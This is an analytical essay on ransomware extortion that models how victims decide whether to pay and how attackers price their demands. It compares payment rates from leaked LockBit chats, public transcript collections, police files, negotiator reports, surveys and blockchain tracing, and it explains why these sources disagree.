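# Ransom negotiation records as evidence about extortion between automated agents

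## How ransomware extortion works and how to model it

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key that the attacker holds. The attacker then demands money. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces the modern trade to CryptoLocker, a 2013 program whose makers combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. For some years after that, attackers mostly set a fixed and fairly small price. They now target companies, hospitals and public bodies, and they negotiate the price. Many also copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) quotes one professional negotiator's figures, in which the average payment rose from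 about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025.

The haggling mostly happens in a chat window, and some of the chats survive. People who study AI agents read them because theory only takes them so far. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents of any kind, treats extortion as a pattern of payoffs: carrying out the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener, so both do better than the worst case if the target pays. On that level extortion looks just like haggling over gains from trade. But nobody can read off a payoff pattern how often targets pay or whether threateners keep their word. The ransom chats contain real coercive bargaining, in text, with up to millions of dollars at stake, and an agent built on a language model would bargain in text too. (The people in the chats are still people, and what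 holds for them may fail for software.)

### One incident, from entry to payment

In July 2020, attackers broke into CWT, an American travel management firm with annual revenue of $1.5 billion. Stubbs (2020), a Reuters reporter, could follow the bargaining because the chat was open to anyone who found it.

Attackers, or brokers who sell them access, usually collect ways into many networks at once and then pick out the organisations that look able to pay. Inside CWT's network, the attackers copied files, ran a program called Ragnar Locker to encrypt what they could reach, and left a ransom note on the infected machines. They claimed to have two terabytes of data, including financial reports and employees' salary details, and to have knocked out 30,000 computers. A person familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company believed the number of computers was considerably lower.

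The attackers opened with a demand of $10 million to restore the files and delete the stolen copies. They argued that this was "probably much cheaper" than lawsuits and a damaged reputation. CWT's representative, speaking for the chief financial officer, replied that the pandemic had hit the company badly. The two sides settled on $4.5 million, a discount of 55%. On 28 July, the attackers' wallet received 414 bitcoin, which outsiders could confirm on the blockchain, the public ledger of bitcoin payments. CWT said its systems were back online.

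Other groups open differently. The notes left by a group called Akira contain no price, according to FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory that the two American agencies updated with partners in November 2025. The victim finds a code and an address on Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, and learns the price only after making contact. In an Akira chat that Meurs and colleagues reproduce, the attacker first asks whether the person typing has authority to negotiate, then demands $1,000,000 and offers to decrypt two or three small files as proof that the key works. A few lines later, the attacker admits to having taken no data, though the opening message had mentioned a list of stolen data, and asks for a counteroffer.

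Plenty of cases never get that far. Meurs and colleagues break the negotiation into six decisions:

- whether the attacker is open to bargaining;
- whether the victim answers;
- whether the attacker offers a discount;
- how large the discount is;
- whether the victim pays;
- whether the attacker comes back for more.

One study covers 481 ransomware attacks on organisations, using files from the Dutch police and an incident response firm (a company that victims hire to contain and repair the damage). The victim paid in 119 of these attacks.

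### Who sits on each side

The attacker is usually several people who may not know each other. An operator runs the ransomware brand and maintains its tools, and affiliates carry out attacks under that brand for a share of the ransom. The operator commonly supplies the encryption software, the chat platform and the leak site, a page where the group names victims and publishes the data of those who don't pay. How they divide the money varies. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) compared three of the largest brands using more than 500 sources. LockBit's affiliates collected the ransom themselves and passed 20% to the operator, BlackCat's operator paid its affiliates up to 90%, and Conti paid its affiliates a wage.

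This division of labour matters to anyone bargaining with them, because the brand may not control its affiliate or even know what the affiliate has done. After the attack on Royal Mail, Britain's postal service, LockBit denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate was behind it. In the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American health payments company, Change paid $22 million and BlackCat's operators kept all of it. The cheated affiliate then announced that it still had the stolen data. Phipps and Nurse describe this as deception inside the group, but Change had also paid one party for something another party held.

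The victim's side includes the organisation itself, often a negotiator, and sometimes an insurer. The negotiator, who may be an employee or a hired specialist, acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money and files are at stake. The insurer's effect on the decision to pay is hard to predict. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, distinguishes the ways a policy can encourage payment from the ways it can discourage it. For instance, a policy that covers the ransom makes paying cheaper for the victim, while one that covers lost business makes refusing cheaper.

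### Paying for repair and paying for silence

Encryption extortion means demanding money for the key to files that the attacker has already locked. The harm has been done by the time the ransom note appears, so payment buys repair. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, paid 75 bitcoin the day after criminals locked its network in May 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported that the money was for a decryption key. A victim can compare the key with other means of repair, above all its own backups. The attacker can also decrypt a sample before the victim pays, and within days of payment the victim knows whether the full key works.

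In data-theft extortion, the attacker copies the victim's data and demands money not to publish it. The victim's files still work, so backups don't help. The harm would come later, if at all. The victim can't verify that payment has worked, because the attacker can't prove that no copy remains and could still publish the data after a year of silence. Payment also can't prevent some of the harm. LockBit tried to pressure Royal Mail with the threat of a data protection fine, but Royal Mail could have paid the ransom in full and still been fined. NCSC and NCA point out that a victim can be liable for failing to protect data whether or not the data ever appears on a leak site.

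"Double extortion" combines data theft with encryption, as in the CWT case. Some groups choose between the two according to the victim. They encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics companies, which can't operate without them, and only steal data from law firms and healthcare providers, where privacy matters most.

Ransomware also reverses an old problem about threats. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. In Ellsberg's account, punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt it will happen. A ransomware attacker hardly has this problem, because withholding a key takes no effort and posting files that are already copied takes little. Keeping the promise after being paid takes more work, at least with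 encryption, since a victim may need days of help to get its systems running again.

### What a victim should be willing to pay

The victim's choice fits in one line of arithmetic. Let L be the loss, in money, that the victim suffers if the harm goes ahead. Let hN be the chance of that harm without payment, and hP the chance of it despite payment. A victim who refuses expects to lose hN × L. A victim who pays a ransom r expects to lose r + hP × L. So the victim should pay only if

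r < (hN − hP) × L

The right-hand side is the victim's reservation price, the most it would pay. Suppose L = $1,000,000 and hN = 0.8. If hP is 0.3, the ceiling is 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500,000. If hP is 0.7, the ceiling is $100,000. The threat is equally believable and the damage equally large in both cases, so the ceiling falls by four fifths only because the attacker's promise is less reliable.

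Both chances are the victim's beliefs. Threat credibility, how likely the target thinks harm is if it refuses, depends on hN. Promise credibility, how likely the target thinks payment is to prevent or repair the harm, depends on hP, and a low hP means a credible promise. Victims can have little basis for either belief. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, note that a victim with misconfigured monitoring often can't tell whether anyone copied its data, while the attacker has trouble judging what the data is worth. Some attackers exploit the victim's uncertainty. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, model criminals who signal a theft to raise the demand, and victims who know the signal may be false. The generic opening line in the Akira chat, about data that nobody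 had taken, would be a small example.

Distrust alone can reduce the ceiling to zero. *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, which the Australian Institute of Criminology published in 2026, draws on interviews with 33 victims. The vast majority had refused to pay because they distrusted the offenders, and victims commonly found their own ways to restore their data. In the model's terms, they put hP close to hN, and hN was not very high. Thirty-three interviews can't establish a payment rate, but they suggest that victims reason roughly in line with the model.

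L includes only harm that payment can still affect, so it excludes money already lost to downtime. The bargaining model in *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reflects this by lowering the value of recovering the files as losses accumulate. Suppose an outage would cost $50,000 a day for 20 days. L is $1,000,000 on the first day and $500,000 after ten days. With hN = 0.8 and hP = 0.3, the ceiling falls from $500,000 to $250,000 over that time, so delay hurts the victim but also reduces what the attacker can hope to collect. In double extortion, the victim should calculate the ceiling separately for the locked files and the stolen data, then add the two. If a firm has excellent backups, its whole ceiling may come from the stolen data.

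The formula assumes that the victim cares only about expected cost, but a company that the loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay more than the ceiling. It also leaves out the legal risk of paying a group under sanctions and the limit on how much money the victim can raise.

Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, offer the closest published relative of this model. They adapted a game that the economist Reinhard Selten devised for kidnapping. The criminal names a price, the victim may offer less, and a low offer carries some risk that the criminal destroys the files in anger. Write a for that risk when the victim offers nothing, and b for the chance that the files are lost even after payment. If the criminal is sure not to be caught, the best demand works out as

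(a / (1 + a)) × (1 − b) × L

Here b takes the place of hP, so a one-in-ten chance of a useless key lowers the ransom by a tenth. The first factor is one third at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 0. A criminal known to be perfectly calm would accept any positive offer, so the victim would offer next to nothing.

### When attacking pays, and for how long

An attack is worth making if the payment rate times the average payment exceeds the attacker's costs of attacking and bargaining. The payment rate is the share of victims who pay, so it depends on which victims are counted. In the 481 Dutch cases, 119 victims paid, about 25%. If the average payment were $500,000 (a figure invented for this example), each victim would bring in about $124,000 on average, and an affiliate who gives the operator 20% would keep about $99,000. According to NCSC and NCA, brokers sell access to a company's network for thousands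 of dollars, which leaves room for profit even if many attacks fail.

Bargaining also takes time and skill, and an attacker busy with one victim is neglecting others. Meurs and colleagues expect attackers to haggle only where the likely ransom justifies the effort, and to give everyone else a fixed price. Cartwright and colleagues derive a similar minimum from their game. Ignoring the risk of arrest, attacking is profitable only if the victim's loss is at least (1 + a) / a times the cost of dealing with that victim, or three times the cost when a = 0.5.

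An extortion equilibrium combines the victim's condition and the attacker's. Attackers find threats profitable, targets respond as best they can, and neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. For example, say a quarter of victims face the loss above, with L = $1,000,000, hN = 0.8 and hP = 0.3, and the rest have good backups and never pay. An attack costs $50,000, and attackers refuse to haggle. They will ask for just under $500,000, and the vulnerable quarter will pay because refusing would cost slightly more in expectation. An attacker would earn less with a lower demand and nothing with a higher one. At just under $500,000, attackers take in nearly $125,000 per attack, which is more than the attack costs, so the attacks continue.

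If hP rises to 0.7, victims will pay at most $100,000 and an attack brings in at most $25,000. Because an attack still costs $50,000, attacks stop, even though defences haven't improved and nobody has been arrested.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result more formally. In their game, releasing the files costs the attacker more than deleting them. If victims can learn nothing about an attacker's past behavior, then in the only equilibrium the victim refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the files. If later targets can learn about an attacker's record and use it in deciding whether to pay, the attacker has a reputation to protect. Victims then pay any ransom that is below both the value of the files and what they can afford, and the attacker releases the files. Whether a reputation is worth protecting depends on how much future business the attacker expects.

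One victim's refusal to pay doesn't change this. In the example, refusing leaves the victim with an expected loss of $800,000, while any benefit from discouraging attackers goes to others who haven't yet been attacked. Cartwright and colleagues call these effects spillovers, and because of them they think governments or another outside party will have to step in.

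## Choosing records and counting who pays

An attacker's profit depends on the share of victims who pay, and published figures for that share vary widely even for a single ransomware brand, from 8% to 54% for LockBit. Victims may have behaved differently in the two cases, but a good part of the gap comes from which victims the researchers counted. Police files cover victims who went to the police, a negotiation firm's files cover its clients, and the blockchain shows only victims who paid. Anyone using these records needs to know how cases get into them, which victims are missing, and whether the records are genuine.

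### What the attackers left behind

On 7 May 2025, an unknown hacker defaced the site that LockBit's affiliates used to run their attacks and posted a copy of its database. The copy covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 and contains 208 chats with 4,423 messages. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, found that the chats ranged from a single unanswered message to exchanges of more than 300 messages, and that some included requests for refunds.

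Compass Security, a security firm, counted 16 payments in the 208 chats that LockBit's software opened, a rate of about 8%. In 111 of those chats the victim never made contact, so the rate among victims who started talking, in the other 97 chats, was about 17%.

Even 208 isn't an accurate count of victims. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) suspect from the visit logs that researchers were repeatedly opening many of the chats to look for news, and they analysed only 51 chats. The security company Trellix, in *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak*, started from 156 client organisations, excluded test cases and targets with no negotiation, and counted 103 negotiating victims and 18 payments. Compass Security counted fewer payments, which is another reason not to treat the payment rate as precise. Two of the chats are with Russian public bodies, to which LockBit apologised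 and offered free decryption, so their non-payment isn't comparable with that of other victims.

*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reports a third payment rate for the same leak, 11.5%, or 18 of 156 companies. They also did the most to check that the leak was genuine. They found 18 bitcoin addresses in the chats and followed them on the blockchain, where LockBit's commission of about 20% moved within 24 hours of each ransom. The layout of the database fitted screenshots that British police had published after seizing LockBit's earlier systems. Of the 39 organisations that LockBit's leak site named during the period, 29 appear in the database. The researchers could verify the organisations behind 101 of the 132 web domains listed for victims.

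The same kind of check shows why LockBit's own statements deserve less trust than its database. LockBit boasted of earning $100,000 a month from registration fees, but Trellix could trace only $10,000 to $11,000 over the whole life of the panel.

A genuine leak can still be incomplete. Gray and colleagues found that 35 client records and 23 bitcoin address records were missing. The gaps come in blocks, which suggests that somebody deleted the records deliberately. Compass Security raises the possibility that LockBit removed successful cases. Each confirmed payment had its own commission address, so the missing addresses could account for at most about 23 more payments. Adding those payments and all 35 missing clients would raise the payment rate across all chats from 8% to 16%. The true rate is probably lower than 16%, but nothing in the leak rules that figure out.

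It is also unclear how well the leak represents LockBit. The operator called the hacked site a "lite" panel, open to anyone who paid $777, and Castaño and colleagues found that 62 of its 75 accounts were tagged "newbie". Trellix doubts that the distinction meant much, since established affiliates also used the panel. One affiliate, known as Christopher, collected 8 of the 18 payments from 14 victims. The other affiliates collected 10 payments from 89 negotiating victims, a rate of 11%, compared with 17% when Christopher is included.

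Gray and colleagues compare their 11.5% payment rate with a rate of 54.1%, taken from British police disclosures, for LockBit 3.0, the version in use from 2022 to 2024. They attribute the drop to the police operation that disrupted the group in 2024. The operation surely caused some of it, but the earlier figure describes LockBit at its peak and the later one describes a panel full of newcomers, so the comparison mixes the effect of the police with a change in who was attacking.

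### Transcripts that somebody collected

Public collections cover many more groups. *Negotiation Analytics*, a page on the ransomware-tracking site Ransomware.live, lists 278 negotiations with 29 groups. Of these negotiations, 77 (27.7%) ended in a confirmed payment. The data come from Julien Mousqueton and Valéry Marchive, a French journalist who also keeps a collection called Ransomchats, so adding the two collections together would probably count many chats twice.

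These collections contain only chats that somebody got hold of. Meurs and colleagues used 237 transcripts, which they describe as chats that ransomware groups had already published on their leak sites. Outsiders can also find a chat that is still open, as happened with CWT. A group has more reason to publish its talks with a victim who refused to pay than with one who paid, so published chats should overrepresent refusals. The LockBit 3.0 figures are consistent with this, since only 3 of its 45 public transcripts (6.7%) ended in payment, compared with the 54% that Gray and colleagues give for the same version.

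The overall payment rate also changes for reasons unrelated to victims. In the July 2025 snapshot by Meurs and colleagues, the group counts add up to 53 payments out of 237, or 22%. Much of the rise to 27.7% since then comes from one group, Nightspire, which added 11 transcripts and 10 payments. Without it, the rate would be 25%. Some of the rise didn't come from new transcripts. Both counts include 20 chats with the group REvil, but the share that paid went from 35% to 45%, so either somebody revised the outcomes or the transcripts changed.

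Outcomes are hard to code because a saved chat may break off before the end. Ransomware.live counts confirmed payments, so a victim who paid after the last saved message is recorded as not paying. The payment rate also varies with chat length. In the July 2025 snapshot, none of the 43 chats with ten messages or fewer ended in payment. Excluding them raises the rate from 22% to 27%, and among chats with more than 50 messages it is 45%. Someone who reads only the long chats will therefore conclude that almost half of victims pay.

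An older and larger set comes from Hack and Wu, analysts at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company owned by NCC Group. They gathered 681 negotiations from 2019 involving one ransomware strain, and 30 from late 2020 and early 2021 involving another. In the 2019 set, 116 victims (17%) paid. For the second strain, they report that 15 of 105 victims (14%) paid. Since there were only 30 negotiations, most of the 105 presumably never bargained. If all 15 payers negotiated, then half of the victims who negotiated paid, so the payment rate again depends on whether it is calculated from all victims or only those who negotiated.

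Hack and Wu understandably withhold the names of the strains and the origin of the chats to protect their sources, but this means nobody else can check whether the chats are authentic or complete. They also say they can't be certain that the victims they studied represent the wider population.

### Chats that victims never meant to share

None of these victims agreed to have their chats used in research, and the chats can include a company's bank statements or its claims that it can't afford the ransom. To protect victims, Meurs and colleagues followed the Menlo principles, a set of ethical guidelines for research on information technology. They anonymised the cases, slightly altered the amounts and left out the name of the ransomware group in their case studies. Gray and colleagues removed identifying details before releasing their version of the LockBit data.

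Trellix, by contrast, published a line for each victim with whatever it had on revenue, country, industry, demand and payment. A competitor might recognise a firm from these details. Identifying a victim, even by accident, also carries out part of the extorter's threat, which seems a good reason to publish only counts where they are enough.

### Victims, police and negotiators

Meurs and colleagues started with 525 police reports and 116 cases from an incident response firm. Removing attempted attacks, attacks on private individuals, and duplicates left 481 Dutch attacks. Because this record starts with the attack, it includes victims who never answered the attacker. Its payment rate of 24.7% is therefore a better guide to how often attacks end in payment than the rate in any chat collection.

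The main weakness of the data is that many victims don't report attacks. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of Dutch victims go to the police. The overall payment rate would be about 17% if the other 60% paid half as often as the victims on file, and about 40% if they paid twice as often. Nobody knows which is closer. The response firm's cases may skew the data the other way, since victims who used such a firm were much more likely to negotiate. The data also end on 1 January 2023, and outsiders can't inspect the files.

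Coveware negotiates with extorters on behalf of victims and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software. Coveware's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts the payment rate among its clients at 19% for the second quarter of 2026, and at 15% for those who faced only data-theft extortion. The company says its casework isn't a representative sample of the market.

The direction of the bias is unclear. Victims who restore everything from backups never call a negotiator, which should make Coveware's payment rate too high. But Coveware tells its clients to treat non-payment as the starting point, and victims who want to pay quietly may not call either, which should make the rate too low. The mix of clients also changes from quarter to quarter, so the jump in Coveware's rate from 28% to 36% between the first and second quarters of 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that victims in general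 became more willing to pay.

Surveys reach victims who told neither the police nor a negotiator. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to question IT and security managers in 17 countries between January and March 2026. Ransomware had hit 2,158 of their organisations in the previous year, and 1,214 of those had their data encrypted. Of the 1,214, 48% paid.

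That 48% counts only organisations that said they had paid the ransom and got their data back, because the survey asked how they recovered their data. Organisations that paid and received nothing had no reason to choose that answer, and neither did those that paid only to stop stolen data from being published. The survey also leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 employees, and nobody can audit the answers.

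The payment rate depends heavily on the denominator, though. Of the organisations hit, 41% had stopped the attack before any encryption. Forty-eight per cent of 1,214 is about 583 organisations, which is 27% of all 2,158. The same answers can therefore be reported as half of victims paying or about a quarter. The 48% figure is probably the fairer comparison with the Dutch cases, because Meurs and colleagues also excluded failed attacks. The Sophos rate is still about twice as high, and differences in the period and the size of the organisations may explain some of that.

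### Following the money

Tracing payments avoids the problem of asking people whether they paid. Every bitcoin payment is public, but the addresses carry no names, so analysts must distinguish ransoms from ordinary transfers. They usually begin with addresses from ransom notes, leaks or victims' reports. They then group addresses that fund the same transaction, since the sender normally controls all of them.

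Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, added a method that starts from the payer. Attackers try to cover their tracks after receiving a ransom, but the negotiators who pay on behalf of victims have little reason to hide their earlier transactions. An earlier study of the Conti group had found that more than 70% of the ransoms it examined came from one cluster of addresses, which Cable and colleagues think belongs to a negotiator. The Conti study identified further ransoms by how money moved through an address. Nearly all the money had come from a reputable exchange, the recipient split it by an exact percentage, as an operator and an affiliate would, and some of it went on to an address already linked to the group.

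Cable and colleagues applied the approach to all ransomware groups and found 465 new addresses that had received $401 million. They also found 76 payments, worth $115 million, that were already in Ransomwhere, a public database to which anyone can report a ransom. This overlap is a reassuring check on the method. Searching outward from the known payments added 256 addresses and $276 million. With the relevant part of Ransomwhere included, the public dataset totaled $917 million across 1,013 addresses.

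It still misses a lot. Cable and colleagues list totals from Chainalysis, the best-known commercial tracing firm, that add up to almost $3.8 billion for 2019 to 2023, about four times as much. A method that starts from one negotiator will over-represent victims who could afford that negotiator. Some ransoms are also paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency built to hide its transactions, and Trellix couldn't follow any of LockBit's Monero wallets.

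The commercial totals cover more but are harder to check. Chainalysis receives information from police, banks and response firms, but doesn't publish the addresses. It is probably not inventing payments. Marrinan (2026) writes in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing firms report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, so their errors are mostly omissions. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) uses reports that banks file with the US Treasury to put payments in 2023 at $1.1 billion, the same figure that Chainalysis initially published. The match gives Chainalysis's total only limited support, because the Treasury sees only what banks report to it, while Chainalysis counts payments worldwide.

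Published totals grow because they omit payments to ransom addresses that analysts identify only after the year has ended. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, raised its total for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million, about 10%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* shows that the 2023 figure had risen from $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion. The first estimate for 2020 was $350 million, and later ones were above $900 million.

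Year-on-year comparisons can mislead because Chainalysis tends to revise its estimates upward. It reported $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, down 8% from $892 million for 2024. But the 2025 figure is a first estimate, and the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. Comparing the two first estimates gives a rise of about 1%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million, at which point the fall would disappear.

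The survey and the tracing also give very different payment amounts. Of the 530 organisations that gave Sophos a payment amount, 48% paid $1 million or more. Those payments total at least $250 million, nearly a third of everything Chainalysis traced worldwide for 2025. The median payment was $769,000 in the survey and about $60,000 in Chainalysis's data. Either tracing misses many large ransoms or the survey overstates them, and quite possibly both. Sophos surveys only organisations with at least 100 employees, which would explain a higher median but not how so few respondents could account for so much of the world's total.

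### What Chainalysis divides by

Blockchain tracing alone can't produce a payment rate, because the blockchain records payments but not refusals. Chainalysis gives a rate of 28% for 2025, but its report contains no formula. The figure seems to rest on leak-site posts, because the report compares a 50% rise in claimed victims, counted by the tracking service eCrime.ch, with roughly flat payments, and says that because of "this dynamic" the share of victims who paid "potentially" reached a record low. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reproduces the chart under a caption about "conversion rates", which also suggests that the rate is payments divided by attacks.

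Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. Coveware's quarterly rates for 2024 are between 25% and 36%, so the two companies almost certainly measure different things. Chainalysis's own rates for 2024 also differ. A year before the Computing article, TechRadar covered its research under the headline *Less than half of ransomware incidents end in payment*, and the law firm Jones Walker quoted it as finding that 30% of the victims who entered negotiations had paid. The three Chainalysis rates for 2024 probably have different denominators.

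If leak-site posts are in the denominator, more posts lower the payment rate even if victims are just as willing to pay. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports nearly 8,000 posts for 2025, up 50%, which implies about 5,300 in 2024. If the rate is payments divided by posts and the number of payments stayed constant, the extra posts alone would cut it from 63.8% to 42.5%. To reach 28.8%, the number of payments must also have fallen by about a third. If Chainalysis instead divides payments by payments plus posts, the extra posts would lower the rate only to 54%, and payments must have fallen by about two thirds. Under both definitions, the increase in posts explains only part of the drop.

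More posts may also simply mean that fewer victims are paying, because groups post the ones who refuse, as an expert pointed out on a livestream of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If groups attacked 10,000 victims and posted everyone who refused and nobody else, a 40% payment rate would produce 4,000 payments and 6,000 posts. Dividing payments by posts would give 67%. A 30% payment rate would produce 3,000 payments and 7,000 posts, which gives 43%. The true rate would have fallen by a quarter and the reported one by more than a third. By the same arithmetic, a reported 28.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%, which is within Coveware's range for 2025. This is speculation about a formula nobody has published, but it would explain why the two companies' figures were so far apart in 2024 and so close a year later.

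On real leak sites, the number of posts can be far higher or far lower than the number of victims who didn't pay, depending on the group. Chainalysis warns that some posts are fake, and that a post doesn't prove the victim refused to pay. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied other groups' lists. The National Law Review reports that after the police action against LockBit, as many as 68% of its posts were repeats or inventions. Other victims never appear on a leak site. According to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, some groups don't have one. Trellix found 103 negotiating victims in the LockBit database, 85 of whom hadn't paid, but only 12 of the 103 had appeared on LockBit's site by two days after the hack.

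### The rates side by side

| Record | Payment rate | Share of whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass Security, LockBit leak | 8% (16 of 208) | All chats | Dec 2024 to Apr 2025 |
| Gray and colleagues, LockBit leak | 11.5% (18 of 156) | Companies listed as targets | Dec 2024 to Apr 2025 |
| Compass Security, LockBit leak | 17% (16 of 97) | Chats in which the victim made contact | Dec 2024 to Apr 2025 |
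| Hack and Wu, smaller set | 14% (15 of 105) | Victims of one strain | Late 2020 to early 2021 |
| Hack and Wu, larger set | 17% (116 of 681) | Negotiations with another strain | 2019 |
| Coveware by Veeam, data theft only | 15% | Clients whose files stayed usable | Q2 2026 |
| Coveware by Veeam, all cases | 19% | Clients | Q2 2026 |
| Meurs and colleagues, Dutch cases | 24.7% (119 of 481) | Successful attacks on organisations that reached the police or one response firm | 2019 to 2022 |
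| Meurs and colleagues, transcripts | 22% (53 of 237) | Public transcripts in July 2025 | Several years |
| Ransomware.live | 27.7% (77 of 278) | Public transcripts in a later count | Several years |
| Chainalysis | 28% | Unpublished; probably involves leak-site posts | 2025 |
| Sophos, all victims | 27% (about 583 of 2,158) | Organisations hit, including attacks that failed | Year to early 2026 |
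| Sophos, headline rate | 48% (of 1,214) | Organisations whose data the attackers encrypted | Year to early 2026 |
| Gray and colleagues, from police disclosures | 54.1% | Companies that LockBit 3.0 compromised | 2022 to 2024 |

Several payment rates fall between 24% and 28%, but they are shares of different groups, so they don't show that about a quarter of victims pay. The rate among victims who reached a chat should be higher than the rate among all victims. When the two are equal, something else must differ as well, so the agreement is at least partly luck. Rates in most of these series have also been falling, so old and new rows aren't directly comparable.

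### Matching the record to the question

The safest approach is to write the question as a fraction before looking for a number, because "How often do victims pay?" can't be answered without specifying which victims belong in the denominator. That choice mostly determines which records to use.

- To estimate how often an attack earns money, use a record that begins with the attack and keeps the victims who never replied, such as the Dutch cases. It is the wrong record if every case in it contains a conversation.
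- To study how bargaining unfolds, use transcripts, and report results by group. Be suspicious if one group or one affiliate supplies most of the payments, or if dropping the very short chats changes the answer.
- To estimate the total amount of money, use traced payments and treat a recent total as a floor. Comparing a fresh estimate with an old one that has had time to grow will produce a false decline.
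- To estimate what a particular kind of victim does, use a survey or a negotiation firm's cases that cover that kind of victim. A median payment ten times higher than in another record is a sign that the two cover different populations, or that one of them is wrong.
- To follow a trend, stay with one source and check that cases have entered it in the same way throughout. A denominator that moves with the outcome, as leak-site posts do, exaggerates the trend.
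- To learn what happens after a refusal or a payment, use a record that continues after the chat ends. Police and response firm files often do, and transcripts often don't.

Counting only the victims that negotiated overstates LockBit's income per attack by about half, because it leaves out the companies that stayed silent. Trellix estimates that LockBit's affiliates collected about $2.34 million in 18 payments, or $130,000 on average. Since 11.5% of listed companies paid, that is about $15,000 per listed company. Of the 103 victims that negotiated, 17.5% paid, which gives nearly $23,000 per negotiating victim. Both averages depend on one victim that paid about $2 million. Without that payment, the income per listed company falls below $3,000.

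## Explaining how the price is set

Apart from that one payment of about $2 million, the ransoms in the leaked LockBit chats averaged roughly $20,000. Some of that spread is deliberate, because attackers practise price discrimination, charging each victim according to what it will pay. Ideally, an attacker would charge every victim its reservation price, the most that victim would pay, but only the victim knows that figure, and often not precisely. So attackers estimate it, open well above the estimate and then lower their demand.

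### Estimating what a victim would pay

Early ransomware groups didn't vary the price by victim. CryptoLocker, for example, asked everyone for 400 dollars or euros. Hack and Wu, the Fox-IT analysts, describe later groups that did vary it. One charged by volume, at $3,000 per computer for up to nine computers and $260 each for 5,000 or more. The groups in the two sets of chats that Hack and Wu studied based the price on the victim's characteristics, such as its revenue, the number of its servers they had locked or the publicity it could expect.

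The attacker may have read the victim's files before the chat opens. Castaño and colleagues found LockBit affiliates who cited a victim's bank balance, and others who pointed out that the victim's insurance contract could cover the cost. In one of Hack and Wu's chats, an attacker told an insured company, "we will not give you a discount below the amount of your insurance".

Attackers who have stolen a victim's documents can still misjudge how much it can pay. One victim, a Fortune 500 company with revenue of about $17.5 billion, claimed that it could pay at most $2.25 million. The attackers wanted $28.75 million. They defended that figure by estimating that repairs would cost about $10 million, based on a day's labour on each of 5,000 to 6,000 servers at $50 to $65 an hour. The company paid $14.4 million. Hack and Wu suspect that the attackers never studied the accounts closely, because people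 who can break into a network can't necessarily read a complex financial statement. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much cryptocurrency a company could buy within days.

An attacker who doesn't know how much each victim would pay earns less. The following example uses some values from the 2023 signalling model by Meurs and colleagues, scaled to dollars. Recovering without the key would cost any victim $500,000. A leak would cost half of the victims another $500,000, because their data is sensitive, and the rest only $100,000. If they all believe that the attacker has their data, half of them would pay up to $1 million and half up to $600,000. An attacker who could tell them apart would collect $800,000 on average. An attacker who can't, and who has to name one price, would earn the most by asking for $600,000, which everybody would pay. A price of $1 million would bring in only $500,000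 on average. Not knowing each victim's limit therefore reduces this attacker's income by a quarter. In the examples that Meurs and colleagues work through, the loss ranges from nothing to more than 20%.

Haggling can win some of that back. Suppose a week's delay costs the $1 million victims $200,000 each and the $600,000 victims nothing. The attacker asks for just under $800,000 and, if refused, drops to $600,000 a week later. The $1 million victims pay straight away, since waiting would cost them $200,000 and save them slightly less than that. The others wait, and the attacker averages almost $700,000. This works only because delay hurts the high-value victims proportionally more. If delay shrank every victim's ceiling by the same proportion, haggling would earn no more than the single price of $600,000.

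*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2017) concludes that criminals should work out the best price and commit to never negotiating, because if one victim gets a discount, the rest will want it too. That approach suits an attacker with thousands of similar victims better than one whose victims range from a workshop to a Fortune 500 company.

### Whether attackers know the outcome beforehand

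Hack and Wu's best-known finding is that attackers know how much a victim will pay before the talks start. It comes from their 2019 chats, in which the average payment was about $401,000. For the 32 of 116 payers whose annual revenue they knew, they calculated the ransom per million dollars of revenue. Among the ten companies with revenue of at least $100 million, the median was $2,200, and the middle half ran from $1,000 to $3,900. Among the smaller companies, the median was $10,550, and the middle half ran from $3,200 to $13,700. The smaller companies paid less money but a larger share of their revenue. Because most settlements fell within a band, Hack and Wu infer that attackers steer victims towards a price chosen in advance.

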